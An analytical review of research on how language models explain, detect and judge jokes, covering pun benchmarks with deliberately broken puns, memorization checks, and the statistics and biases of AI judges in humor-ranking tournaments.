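*Chumor 2.0* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) uses jokes from Ruo Zhi Ba, a Chinese forum known for absurd logic and wordplay. GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4 Turbo explained the jokes, and five native speakers voted on whether each explanation was complete. In the main test, a model reads a joke and one of these explanations, then judges whether the explanation is complete. The test therefore measures whether models can judge explanations, although the researchers present it as a test of explaining humor.

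The best of ten models scored 60.3%, compared with 78.3% for three native speakers who judged 200 of the items. The voters rejected about 56.5% of the explanations, so a program that always answered "not fully explained" would get that score. When the models answered directly, only ERNIE scored higher. He and colleagues instead compare the 60.3% with guessing, and describe it as ten points better.

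He and colleagues also argue that asking models to reason step by step usually made them worse. Their evidence is a drop, for eight of the ten models, in a correlation measure that does not reward favoring one answer. Accuracy, however, rose for six of the ten, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which went from 54.0% to 60.3%. The decline was clearest for ERNIE. After reasoning, it accepted 96.9% of the inadequate explanations, up from 59.8%, and its accuracy fell to 45.2%.

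Understanding a joke differs from judging an explanation of it, as one of GPT-4o's failures shows. In the joke, a cannibal chef checking his ingredients says that there are plenty of adults but not many children, which in Chinese is a pun on a saying about magnanimity. GPT-4o noticed the pun in its own reasoning but still approved an explanation that missed it.

GPT-4o approved 80% of the inadequate explanations in Chumor even without step-by-step reasoning. When it graded HumorBench, it wrongly marked only about 15% of missing elements as present. The tests differ in language and in what counts as a pass, but much of the gap probably comes from HumorBench's rubric. Checking whether an explanation mentions that "weasel" is an insult is far easier than deciding whether anything important is missing.

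In a separate comparison, one of the researchers wrote explanations for 1,951 jokes, and native-speaking students compared them with the models' explanations. The students chose the human explanation 54% to 60% of the time and judged most of the remaining comparisons to be ties. The paper gives the models' share of wins as 5% to 6% in one place and 2% to 3% in another. Voters had chosen GPT-4's explanation over the human one in about 32% of Hessel and colleagues' comparisons, but they had to pick a winner. Some of GPT-4's wins would presumably have been ties if ties had been allowed.

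The errors suggest that explaining a joke depends on both language and culture. In a sample of 200 jokes, 29.5% of GPT-4o's explanations missed necessary cultural knowledge, compared with 10.5% of ERNIE's, probably because ERNIE was trained on more Chinese text. ERNIE made slightly more mistakes with puns and context. In one joke, a man gets hair extensions during the first lunar month and his uncle comes back to life. The joke reverses a superstition, familiar to Chinese readers, that getting a haircut in that month kills your uncle. GPT-4o missed this and invented a pun on a New Year custom of receiving blessings.

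### What a good explanation is evidence of

A correct explanation is better evidence of understanding than a correct match, but fluency alone is almost no evidence. In another Ruo Zhi Ba joke, a five-step snake, whose victims supposedly die within five steps, is twice as dangerous as the poet Li Bai. Li Bai wrote a famous line about a warrior who kills a man every ten steps. GPT-4o's explanation was that "Li Bai" sounds like the Chinese for "two steps", which it doesn't. This looks like a good explanation because it includes a pun and a reason for the numbers, and a grader who didn't speak Chinese might well accept it.

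A model may also produce a correct explanation from memory. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) introduced a set of Chinese meme explanations collected from websites that could also be in models' training data. HumorBench takes some of its captions from Hessel and colleagues' dataset, which comes with published explanations. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* suggests that the models it tested had probably seen most of the jokes, but a search for explanations of some of them rarely found any. Cardiff University's *Why the long interface* found that models' success at telling puns from ordinary sentences can fall to 20% when the puns are unfamiliar.

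A model that explains jokes well also may not be good at picking the funnier one. People found GPT-3's explanations equally good with and without fine-tuning, and they overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's to those of GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned GPT-3 predicted the *New Yorker* editors' choices at least as well as GPT-4. It had trained on the results of other contests, so it could learn what the editors liked without getting better at explaining why. GPT-4 was 8.5 points better at predicting the crowd's favorites, so understanding the jokes may help more with predicting readers' choices than editors'.

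## Altered and newly written jokes as checks on memorization

Famous jokes are all over the web, often with explanations, so a model that handles one correctly may be recalling what other people wrote about it. It may also be recognizing a familiar sentence pattern. Anyone who knows "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest" can guess that a sentence starting "Old plumbers never die" is a joke before reaching the end. Researchers check for this by changing a familiar joke so that it no longer works and seeing whether models still call it a joke, or by writing new jokes that models are unlikely to have seen.

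Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data would not be enough to keep their content out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains that paraphrases, translations, blog posts and teaching materials can also carry it. New tests still draw on the web, too. The 5,730 samples that *PunGraph* (2026) introduced in September come from online pun resources.

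### Two meanings in one word

Most of these checks use puns, because changing one word usually breaks a pun. A pun contains a word or phrase that brings to mind two meanings, and the rest of the sentence has to support both. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives the example "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me," where "ball" supports one meaning of "hit" and "wondering" supports the other. This pun is homographic because both meanings share one spelling. In a heterographic pun, such as "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the reader has to supply the hidden word, "sale".

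*A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), often called PunEval, was the first systematic study of large language models on puns. It tested eight models on 1,457 puns from the 2017 SemEval competition, along with non-puns, mostly proverbs and other kinds of joke. GPT-4 Turbo recognized 99% of the homographic puns but rejected only 63% of the non-puns. Gemini Pro recognized nearly every pun but rejected only 17% of the non-puns. Adding a definition and six examples to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's rejection rate to 76%.

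Xu and colleagues also asked each question in two ways, one leaning toward "pun" and the other toward "non-pun". Changing the wording cut the share of homographic puns that Mistral-7B recognized from 87% to 33%, but made almost no difference to GPT-4 Turbo. The hidden word was the hardest part of a heterographic pun for the models to explain. GPT-4 Turbo named it 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 55%, compared with 97% for people.

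These puns had been public for seven years, and many follow familiar templates. Zangari and Marcuzzo found six common templates in a cleaned-up version of the dataset, including "Old … never die" and jokes about a man named Tom. In the test portion, 171 of the 173 sentences that used one of these templates were puns, so a program could get nearly all of them right by recognizing the template.

To test whether models rely on joke templates to identify puns, researchers collected 600 puns and 600 non-puns that use the same templates. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" makes it a non-pun. Calculations from the published results show that GPT-4o correctly rejected 98% of the non-puns in the older dataset but 75% of those with a joke template. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 77% to 55%.

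### One pun, broken four ways

Zangari and Marcuzzo then took 200 puns, 100 of each type, and altered each one in four different ways so that it no longer worked as a pun. One of the originals is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on".

- **A synonym of the pun word:** "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern." A wyvern is a kind of dragon, but the word doesn't sound like "drag on".
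- **A synonym of the hidden word:** "Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong." The idea of length remains, but the dragon is gone.
- **A similar sound:** "Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone." This sounds something like the original but makes no sense.
- **A random word:** "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick."

The test has 1,100 items, including 100 plain sentences as a control, and the model has to say whether each one contains a pun. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model, using the prompt that worked best for it on earlier tests. I calculated the last two columns from the others. "Equal mix" is the score the model would get if half the items were real puns and half were broken ones.

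| Model | Real puns | Synonym of pun word | Synonym of hidden word | Similar sound | Random word | Plain sentences | All 1,100 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 37.3 | 58.7 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 60 | 70 |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 88.8 | 29.2 | 44.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 | 90.0 | 54 | 65 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 90.5 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 94.0 | 54 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 92.8 | 26.3 | 40.5 | 19.2 | 32.7 | 94.3 | 47 | 61 |
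| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 41.8 | 84.7 | 46 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | 96.3 | 28.8 | 38.8 | 9.7 | 34.3 | 82.7 | 45 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 89.3 | 40 | 58 |
| Always answers "pun" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 50 |
| Always answers "not a pun" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 50 |

All seven models recognized most of the real puns and rejected most of the plain sentences, but they labeled about two-thirds of the broken puns as puns. They made this mistake most often with the similar-sounding versions. Even when a random word replaced the pun, only GPT-4o and Mistral 3 were right more than half the time.

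Some models justified their answers with an invented second meaning. According to one explanation, the "wyvern" sentence plays on "wizen", meaning to dry up, although nothing in the sentence dries up and the two words sound little alike. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 wrong "pun" answers from each of three models. They found that the sentence didn't support a meaning given in the explanation in 66 of GPT-4o's answers, and that the two words weren't similar enough for a pun in 50. DeepSeek-R1 made these mistakes less often, in 50 and 27 answers respectively.

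In other cases the model seems to have repaired the joke. Given "German sausage jokes are just the sausage", GPT-4o answered that it was a pun on "the wurst", the missing punch line. It may have remembered the joke, but a person who had never heard it could also work out the ending. Unlike GPT-4o, though, a person would probably add that the teller had got it wrong.

Wrong answers on broken puns are therefore weak evidence of memorization. They show that a model accepts sentences that resemble puns, but not whether it does so because it remembers the original, recognizes a template or fills in the missing word. Breaking famous puns and new ones in the same ways would help separate these explanations, because a model could remember only the famous ones.

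*One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) uses a similar method with dad jokes, for example replacing "unbearable" with "intolerable" in a joke about a grizzly. Across all the study's datasets, two language models without task-specific training labeled texts as funny or not funny with 40% to 56% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

### How the mix of items changes the score

A model's overall score on a test like this depends heavily on how many of the items are puns. If *p* is the share of puns, then

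score = *p* × (share of puns accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of non-puns rejected)

A model that always answers "pun" is right only on the puns, so its score is *p*, the share of puns in the test. That is 50% on a balanced test but 18% on this one, where 200 of the 1,100 items are puns. A model that always answers "not a pun" would score 82%, 22 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, without recognizing a single pun.

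The overall scores in the table are therefore low because the models have a strong tendency to answer "pun" on a test where that is usually wrong. On an equal mix of real and broken puns, the same models would score 58% to 70%. That is still poor but better than guessing, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

Zangari and Marcuzzo write that accuracy drops by 50% on this test. That is close to the difference between the models' average accuracy on the older pun dataset (86%) and on the broken puns alone (33%). But more than half of the older dataset consists of puns, while the broken set has none, so a model that tends to answer "pun" would lose points even if broken puns were no harder than other non-puns.

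Comparing only the non-puns from each set is fairer, and the drop is still large. GPT-4o correctly classified 98% of the older non-puns but only 47% of the broken puns. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly classified 82% and 19%.

A test builder could also give credit for a pun only when the model accepts the original and rejects all four broken versions. A model that always answered "pun" or always answered "not a pun" would then score zero. GPT-4o could score at most 32.5%, because it rejected only that share of the similar-sounding versions.

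### Do models fail on new puns?

If models relied mainly on memory, they should miss more new puns than old ones. Zangari and Marcuzzo collected 128 puns, taking some from websites, recalling others and making up the rest, and rewrote each one as a non-pun. They scored models with F1, which combines the share of puns a model finds with the share of its "pun" answers that are right. With the same prompt on both sets, DeepSeek-R1's F1 fell from 91.3 on the older dataset to 79.1 on the new one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 89.1 to 77.9. With the prompt that worked best for it on the new set, GPT-4o's F1 barely changed, from 87.3 to 86.9.

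Scores fell on the new set because models mistook more of the non-puns for puns. These non-puns were rewritten jokes, which made them harder to reject than the proverbs in the older set. All seven models recognized a larger share of the new puns than of the old ones, so the drop doesn't show that they do worse on unfamiliar jokes. GPT-4o, for instance, found 92% of the new puns and 79% of the old.

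The same distinction matters for the 20% success rate that Cardiff University's *Why the long interface* reports for unfamiliar puns. The article is apparently about this study, and the figure probably comes from the broken puns, since the seven models averaged 21% on the similar-sounding versions. If so, it measures how often models rejected sentences that weren't puns, not how often they recognized new puns.

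The 128 puns also weren't all new to the models. The sample item asks what the buffalo said to his son ("Bison"), a joke that has been on the web for years.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2025), in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, made a more serious attempt to use new jokes. The answer to the title's question is "dogma", and all 350 puns in their Phunny benchmark follow the same formula. Each answer must be a real word that begins with the word for the animal, person or object in the question but has a different origin, so "doggy" would not count.

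The researchers wrote the puns by hand, searched the web for each one and had Gemini 1.5 Flash check the top ten results. If a page contained both the question's content and the answer, they dropped the pun. This removed 20 puns, including "What do you call a cow that is scared? Coward." The check would miss a joke that ranked below the top ten results or had since disappeared from the web, so it makes prior exposure less likely but can't rule it out.

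One task tests comprehension by having the model read a pun, report whether it gets the joke, and explain why. The task also includes 700 misleading versions, made by replacing the subject with a related or unrelated word. One example is "What do you call a pet that thinks logically? Rational." The original subject was a rat, so changing it to "pet" removes the pun. In another task, the model receives only the question and has to supply the punch line.

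| | Explained real puns | Rejected misleading puns | Supplied punch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 4.7% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.1% | 15.8% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 70.0% | 29.3% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 16.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6% | 40.3% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 14.9% | 47.7% | 22.4% |
| People | 87.9% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

o3-mini completed the punch lines of 93.9% of the new puns, more than people did, which is evidence against the idea that models can only repeat jokes they have seen. However, the task suits a program with a large vocabulary, because it amounts to finding, for example, a word that starts with "dog" and means "incontrovertibly true".

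o3-mini accepted nearly all the misleading puns. It approved "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer", which works with "car" but not with "van". It also rejected a real pun, "What do you call a car that fixes things? Carpenter", on the grounds that carpenters work with wood. Phi-3.5, a small model, rejected more of the misleading puns than any other model but could explain few of the real ones, so it probably did best because it was more inclined to reject puns in general.

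A third task was to write new puns that followed the formula. When given a subject, o3-mini succeeded 93.5% of the time and people 88.7%, but when o3-mini chose its own subjects, it repeatedly used the same few.

Cocchieri and colleagues present their results as a test of whether models can go beyond memorized material, but they did not report scores on familiar puns of the same kind. Their study therefore doesn't measure how much scores drop on unfamiliar puns. The 20 puns they discarded could have served as a small comparison group.

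### Prompts, people and newer models

People in the Phunny study rejected 90.9% of the misleading puns, even though they had the same instructions as the models. The prompt, "Did you get it?", assumes there is something to get and could invite a "yes", but that alone doesn't seem to explain why the models did worse than people. The 20 volunteers judged 30 items each, so their lead over the models is far too large to be chance.

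Models' answers depend on how the prompt is worded. When Zangari and Marcuzzo asked GPT-4o whether a text contained a pun, it rejected 24% of the random-word versions. When they added a definition and examples and asked it to name the two words behind any pun it found, it rejected 57.5%. Its recognition of real puns fell only slightly, from 99% to 93%.

People may also disagree with the answer key. "Brag gone" sounds enough like "drag on" that a generous reader might hear the original pun, and the models did worst on this kind of change. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that some broken sentences may be accidental puns. They asked their reviewers about this in a pilot, but dropped the questions because the answers were too inconsistent. They report no human score on the 1,100 items, so we don't know how high a careful reader could score. But the ambiguity can't explain why models accepted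 so many sentences with a random word.

*Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people make the opposite mistake with spoken puns. Three people judged 60 recordings and were right 76.7% of the time, but they called only 42% of the recordings puns. GPT-4o Audio was right 73.3% of the time and called 87% of them puns. About two-thirds of the full dataset is puns, so people probably missed some and the model found too many. The sample is small, and the non-puns weren't broken puns, which might have fooled people more often.

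Newer models had the same problem in April 2026. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on captioned pictures, using 445 puns and 890 altered items. In one pun, two pears hold hands above the caption "We make a great pear." One altered version changes the caption's last words to "romantic couple", and another replaces the pears with bananas in both the picture and the caption.

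The table shows results for puns on words that sound the same. The reversed question was whether the item was *not* a pun. The last two columns come from a prompt that included strict rules for what counts as a pun and a request to explain any pun found.

| Model | Puns accepted, plain question | Altered items rejected, plain question | Altered items rejected, reversed question | Puns accepted, with rules and explanation | Altered items rejected, with rules and explanation |
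|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 37.9% | 57.7% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 26.8% | 41.0% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 13.4% | 26.8% | 96.9% | 35.3% |

Reversing the question helped all three models, but they still accepted many altered items, so a tendency to agree with the prompt is only part of the problem. Xu, Sheng and colleagues attribute the larger improvement in the last column to having the models explain, which makes them point to evidence. The strict rules may also have helped, because the plain question didn't include them. A third prompt, which defined puns but asked only for the two words, raised GPT-5.1's rejection rate to 76.8% but left Gemini 3 Pro at 25.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 7.2%.

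GPT-5.1's result with the full prompt shows that a model can reject most broken puns when told what to look for, though it also rejected about a fifth of the real ones. All three models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published results for their successors on this test or on Zangari and Marcuzzo's.

### Have models seen the caption contests?

Models may also have memorized material from the caption contests, because the finalists, the test items and explanations of many of the jokes have been public for years.

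When Vural and colleagues trained their own models, they kept the test cartoons out of the text they used to teach the models about cartoon humor, and they checked that this text shared almost no word sequences with the test captions. But they started from Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba had already trained, and these precautions can't remove anything it learned then.

OpenAI's deal to display content from *The New Yorker*'s publisher, Condé Nast, is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's models were trained on the magazine's captions, since the company could have collected them from the web without it. GPT-4 already matched most captions correctly in 2023, before the companies announced the deal in August 2024.

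The most direct evidence would come from searching the training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English language models, searched openly available training collections for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for o3 or GPT-4o. Researchers can also try to infer from a model's output whether it trained on a particular text, but the methods for doing so may be unreliable. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites two papers with titles about whether these methods work.

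Researchers could instead compare contests from before and after a model's training data ends. The magazine still runs contests, so researchers could build new matching items in the same way as the old ones. If o3 did worse on the new contests, and an older model that had seen neither set did equally well on both, contamination would be the likely cause. However, a year of contests supplies only about 150 finalists, so the comparison would reliably detect a drop of about nine points or more but could easily miss a smaller one.

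A recall test could give clearer evidence from fewer cartoons. A researcher would describe the cartoon with the oversized coffee mugs and ask for the winning caption word for word. Many people could think of a joke about milk. But if a model answered "Can you please pass the cow?" and also gave the exact winning captions for dozens of other old contests and no recent ones, it almost certainly saw those captions in training.

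## Language models as judges of funny writing

A joke-writing test has no answer key, so somebody has to read the jokes and decide which are funnier. Nine models form 36 pairs, and comparing every pair on 300 prompts takes 10,800 judgments. At 20 seconds each, one person would need 60 hours to make every comparison once, and a humor test needs several judges because people disagree so much about what is funny.

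Some organizers use human judges. In SemEval's *MWAHAHA* contest, announced in 2025, programs write jokes that respond to a news headline or contain two rarely combined words. These constraints make it hard to retrieve an old joke from the web. Volunteers and paid raters voted on pairs of entries, according to the MWAHAHA results page. But few researchers can recruit a crowd every time a new model comes out, and some now use AI judges. For *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two language models each make all 10,800 comparisons on the contest's 300 test prompts.

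### How duels become a ranking

In each duel, two models write a joke for the same prompt and a judge picks the funnier one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, then gives each model a strength *s*. The chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose three models play 30 duels per pair, with these results.

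| Duel | Result | Chance that the first model wins, if the strengths are A = 4, B = 2, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20–10 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | 20–10 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | 24–6 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit all three results exactly. Only the ratios matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which doubling a model's strength adds about 120 points. If C's rating is 1000, B's is 1120 and A's is 1241.

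The formula can also fill in missing results. If A and C had never been compared, the other two rows would still imply that A should win 80% of their duels. Researchers can therefore skip many of the duels. When Ajayi and Mitra used only a third of them, the models in first, eighth and ninth place stayed the same.

But the formula uses only wins and losses, so it produces a ranking whatever the judge's reasons were. If the judge always picked the shorter joke, and A's jokes were shorter than B's two times out of three, A would get the same lead over B as in the table. The leaderboard would rank the models by brevity, and a large number of duels would still give it narrow error margins.

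The rating method produces ratings even when the results go in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by 20–10, the three receive equal strengths and tie on the leaderboard, although every pair has a clear winner. Ajayi and Mitra looked for such circles and found none. This suggests that their judges were consistent, but a judge that preferred short jokes could be just as consistent.

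### The HumorRank leaderboard

The two judges were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. For each duel, the judge chose a winner or declared a tie, gave a short reason, and labeled the jokes with features such as wordplay or a weak punchline. For a headline about countries celebrating World Cup qualification, Llama picked a joke about a fan who had helped his team by not washing his lucky socks for six months. In the losing joke, a soccer player brought a ladder to take the excitement "to the next level".

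Ajayi and Mitra had first asked Llama to score jokes instead of comparing them. When it rated jokes on four aspects of humor, 88.5% of them got a total of exactly 70 out of 100. For 30.8% of the headlines, every joke got the same score. Duels pushed the judge to distinguish between jokes, though an early version of the prompt still produced ties about 62% of the time.

The table shows how often each model won on the SemEval prompts.

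| Model | Wins with Llama judging | Wins with Qwen judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.6% | 55.8% |
| HumorGen-7B | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.5% | 8.9% |

The judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. On a second, more varied set of 400 prompts, the top two and bottom two models were the same. Across both sets, the judges picked the same winner in 82.9% of duels.

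HumorGen-7B's high rank is hard to interpret because Llama both ranked its candidate training jokes and judged its output. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) generated 24 candidate jokes for each training prompt, had Llama 3.3 70B rank them, and trained this small model on the top ten. HumorGen-7B therefore learned to write the kind of joke that Llama ranks highly. Qwen had no part in choosing the training jokes and also ranked the model highly, so the model probably learned more than Llama's particular biases. But the two judges agree so often that Qwen's ranking can't rule out a bias common to both.

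### Do the judges agree with people?

Ajayi and Mitra checked their judges against people using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often the raters would differ if someone shuffled all their answers. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. For example, two raters who each choose the left joke half the time would differ on 50% of pairs after shuffling. If they actually differ on 30%, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

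For HumorRank, three master's students judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Agreement (alpha) was 0.416 among the students, 0.432 when Llama was added, and 0.505 between Llama and Qwen. By the calculation above, 0.416 would mean that two students agreed on about 71% of pairs.

However, the paper describes a different calculation. It records each vote as the name of the model, out of nine, that wrote the winning joke. Two votes drawn at random from all 90 pairs would usually name different models, so expected disagreement could be as high as 89%. Within a single pair, only two names are possible, so raters who tossed coins would agree half the time. Their alpha could then be as high as 1 − 0.5/0.89 = 0.44, slightly above the students' score.

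The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, and the paper doesn't report how often the students agreed. Its alpha of 0.658 for the two judges over the whole tournament fits the ordinary left-or-right calculation, so the human check may have used that too. The human check in *HumorGen* suggests otherwise.

#### Sixty pairs of jokes

In that study, three people each chose the funnier joke in 60 pairs. All three agreed on 19 pairs (31.7%). If ties weren't allowed, as the instructions suggest, three people choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), or on 15 pairs on average. They would agree on 19 or more pairs about 15% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that these people shared any taste in jokes.

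When three people choose between two jokes, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. On average, any two of these raters therefore agreed about 54% of the time. If votes were recorded as left or right, alpha for a group with this level of agreement would be below 0.1. Yet Ajayi and Mitra report 0.412 for the three people plus the AI judge, and call it moderate agreement. Recording votes by model name gives roughly that figure, but with the mix of models in this study, raters choosing at random would score about 0.38. The apparent agreement therefore probably comes mostly from how the researchers coded the votes. The HumorRank figures, which the same two researchers calculated, may well have the same problem.

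The AI judge, Llama, matched the majority on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, though Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as well above chance. Llama also matched 52.4% of the individual votes. Together, these percentages imply that it agreed with people on only about 9 of the 19 pairs where all three chose the same answer. Some of those pairs were probably unanimous by chance, but a judge whose choices reflected people's sense of humor should have done better on them than on the pairs where people split.

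Other evidence suggests that a language model isn't a good judge of jokes by default. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, a model asked only to pick the better joke agreed with human preferences on 41%, 32% and 37% of pairs in three datasets. Scores that far below 50% are strange, because reversing every answer would put the judge well above chance. Perhaps ties or unusable answers counted as errors. Programs trained on people's choices scored 64% to 83% on the same datasets, so human preferences there were at least partly predictable.

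### Does a judge prefer its own jokes?

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favor its own output over that of other models. The obvious test is to count how often a judge picks its own joke. Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges partly because, in a trial on five headlines, each picked its own joke in 87.5% of the duels it took part in.

The trial gives almost no evidence that GPT-5 is biased toward its own jokes. In the main tournament, Llama picked GPT-5's jokes in 84.0% of their duels and Qwen picked them in 80.7%. Over the trial's 40 duels, the difference between 87.5% and 84% is about one win. Gemini probably did favor its own jokes, since the other judges picked them in only 62.6% and 55.8% of their duels, but the trial used five headlines and so included only five Gemini jokes.

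A judge can also overrate its own jokes and still rank them low, if they are worse than most of the others. Ajayi and Mitra note that Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, but it gave them slightly more wins than Qwen gave them. Qwen also gave both Qwen models more wins than Llama did. The same was true on the second set of prompts. The differences are only one to four points, and could reflect a preference for a style rather than for an author.

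A better test of self-preference compares the judge's own answer with an equally bad answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced that answer with another model's, also worse than the reference, and measured again. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will often vote for the wrong one, whoever wrote it.

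When Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies, such uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. Some judges were still biased after the correction. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained.

This test would be hard to run on jokes. The researcher would need many human votes to know that two jokes were equally unfunny, and AI judges are supposed to replace those votes.

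In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models repeatedly pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7, with the source of each selection hidden. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the other models' selections 3.79. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

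Chae and colleagues therefore estimated how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were, then checked whether judges still gave their own selections extra points. After they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the extra points averaged 0.003. When they told judges who had made a selection, the label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.4 points compared with "another language model", whether or not the label was true.

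Clearly, test builders should hide the writers' names. But the experiment can't show that self-preference disappears when models judge jokes blind, because the models wrote none of the selections. A model might still give higher scores to jokes with its own phrasing or comic rhythm.

### Position bias and shared taste

To test for position bias, a researcher shows the judge the same two jokes twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the joke shown first both times, it has chosen a different joke each time. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran this test on four judges of article summaries. When they had to choose a winner, reversing the order changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

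The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second summary, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position preference. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a study of judging how easy texts are to read, found that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs. Two competent jokes about the same headline are often a close pair, so the problem may be worse for jokes than for most texts.

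HumorRank varied the order of the jokes between comparisons so that no model would always benefit from going first. But its 10,800 judgments amount to exactly one for each pair of models on each headline, so the judges never saw the same two jokes in both orders. The published results therefore don't show how many verdicts depended on the order of the jokes.

Researchers can also correct for the bias in the ranking itself. *DIAL* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry models can include the order of display. In one version, the chance that *i* wins when its joke comes first is

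g × s_i / (g × s_i + s_j)

where *g* is above 1 if the judge favors the first joke and below 1 if it favors the second. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't improve the judge's taste. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied judges that choose a score from a list, found that balancing the order of the list removed position bias but brought judges closer to people only when the bias had been strong.

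Taste shared among models is harder to detect, because adding another AI judge doesn't help. Llama and Qwen's 82.9% agreement may not show that their judgments are accurate, since two models trained on similar text may overrate the same jokes. Models agreed with each other more than with people when choosing cards in Cards Against Humanity. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) found that three models from different companies all overrated irrelevant answers and AI-written ones in a Japanese joke-writing game.

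Testing whether language models share the same taste in jokes requires jokes that people have already rated, including some written by humans. If the models' errors were independent, two models would rarely misjudge the same joke. When models repeatedly favor the same jokes that people dislike, a panel of ten will give a more confident verdict than one model, but hardly a more accurate one.

### Is it enough to agree as often as people do?

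Ajayi and Mitra defend their judge by comparing it with people. For two of the three students in the HumorRank check, they found no significant difference between how often the students agreed with each other and how often they agreed with Llama (p = 0.808). Because tastes differ, no judge can agree with everyone, so it would be unreasonable to demand more agreement from an AI judge than from another person. If the judge behaved like another randomly chosen reader, thousands of its verdicts would give a good estimate of what readers prefer.

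The difficulty of meeting this standard depends on how much people agree. The table shows how often four judges would match a random reader's choice on pairs where readers' preferences split differently.

| How readers split | Always picks the favorite | Another reader | Coin toss | Always picks the less popular joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% | 50% | 10% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 62.5% | 50% | 25% |
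| 60–40 | 60% | 52% | 50% | 40% |

A judge has to know a good deal about readers' taste to match them as often as they match each other on pairs that split 90–10, but on pairs that split 60–40, random guessing is only two percentage points short of that standard. The raters in the *HumorGen* check agreed with each other about 54% of the time, and it would take more than 1,000 independent judgments to reliably distinguish that from the 50% expected by chance. The study had 60 pairs. Its AI judge passed the test by matching the majority 58.3% of the time, compared with about 55% expected of a fourth person, but random guessing could easily have passed too.

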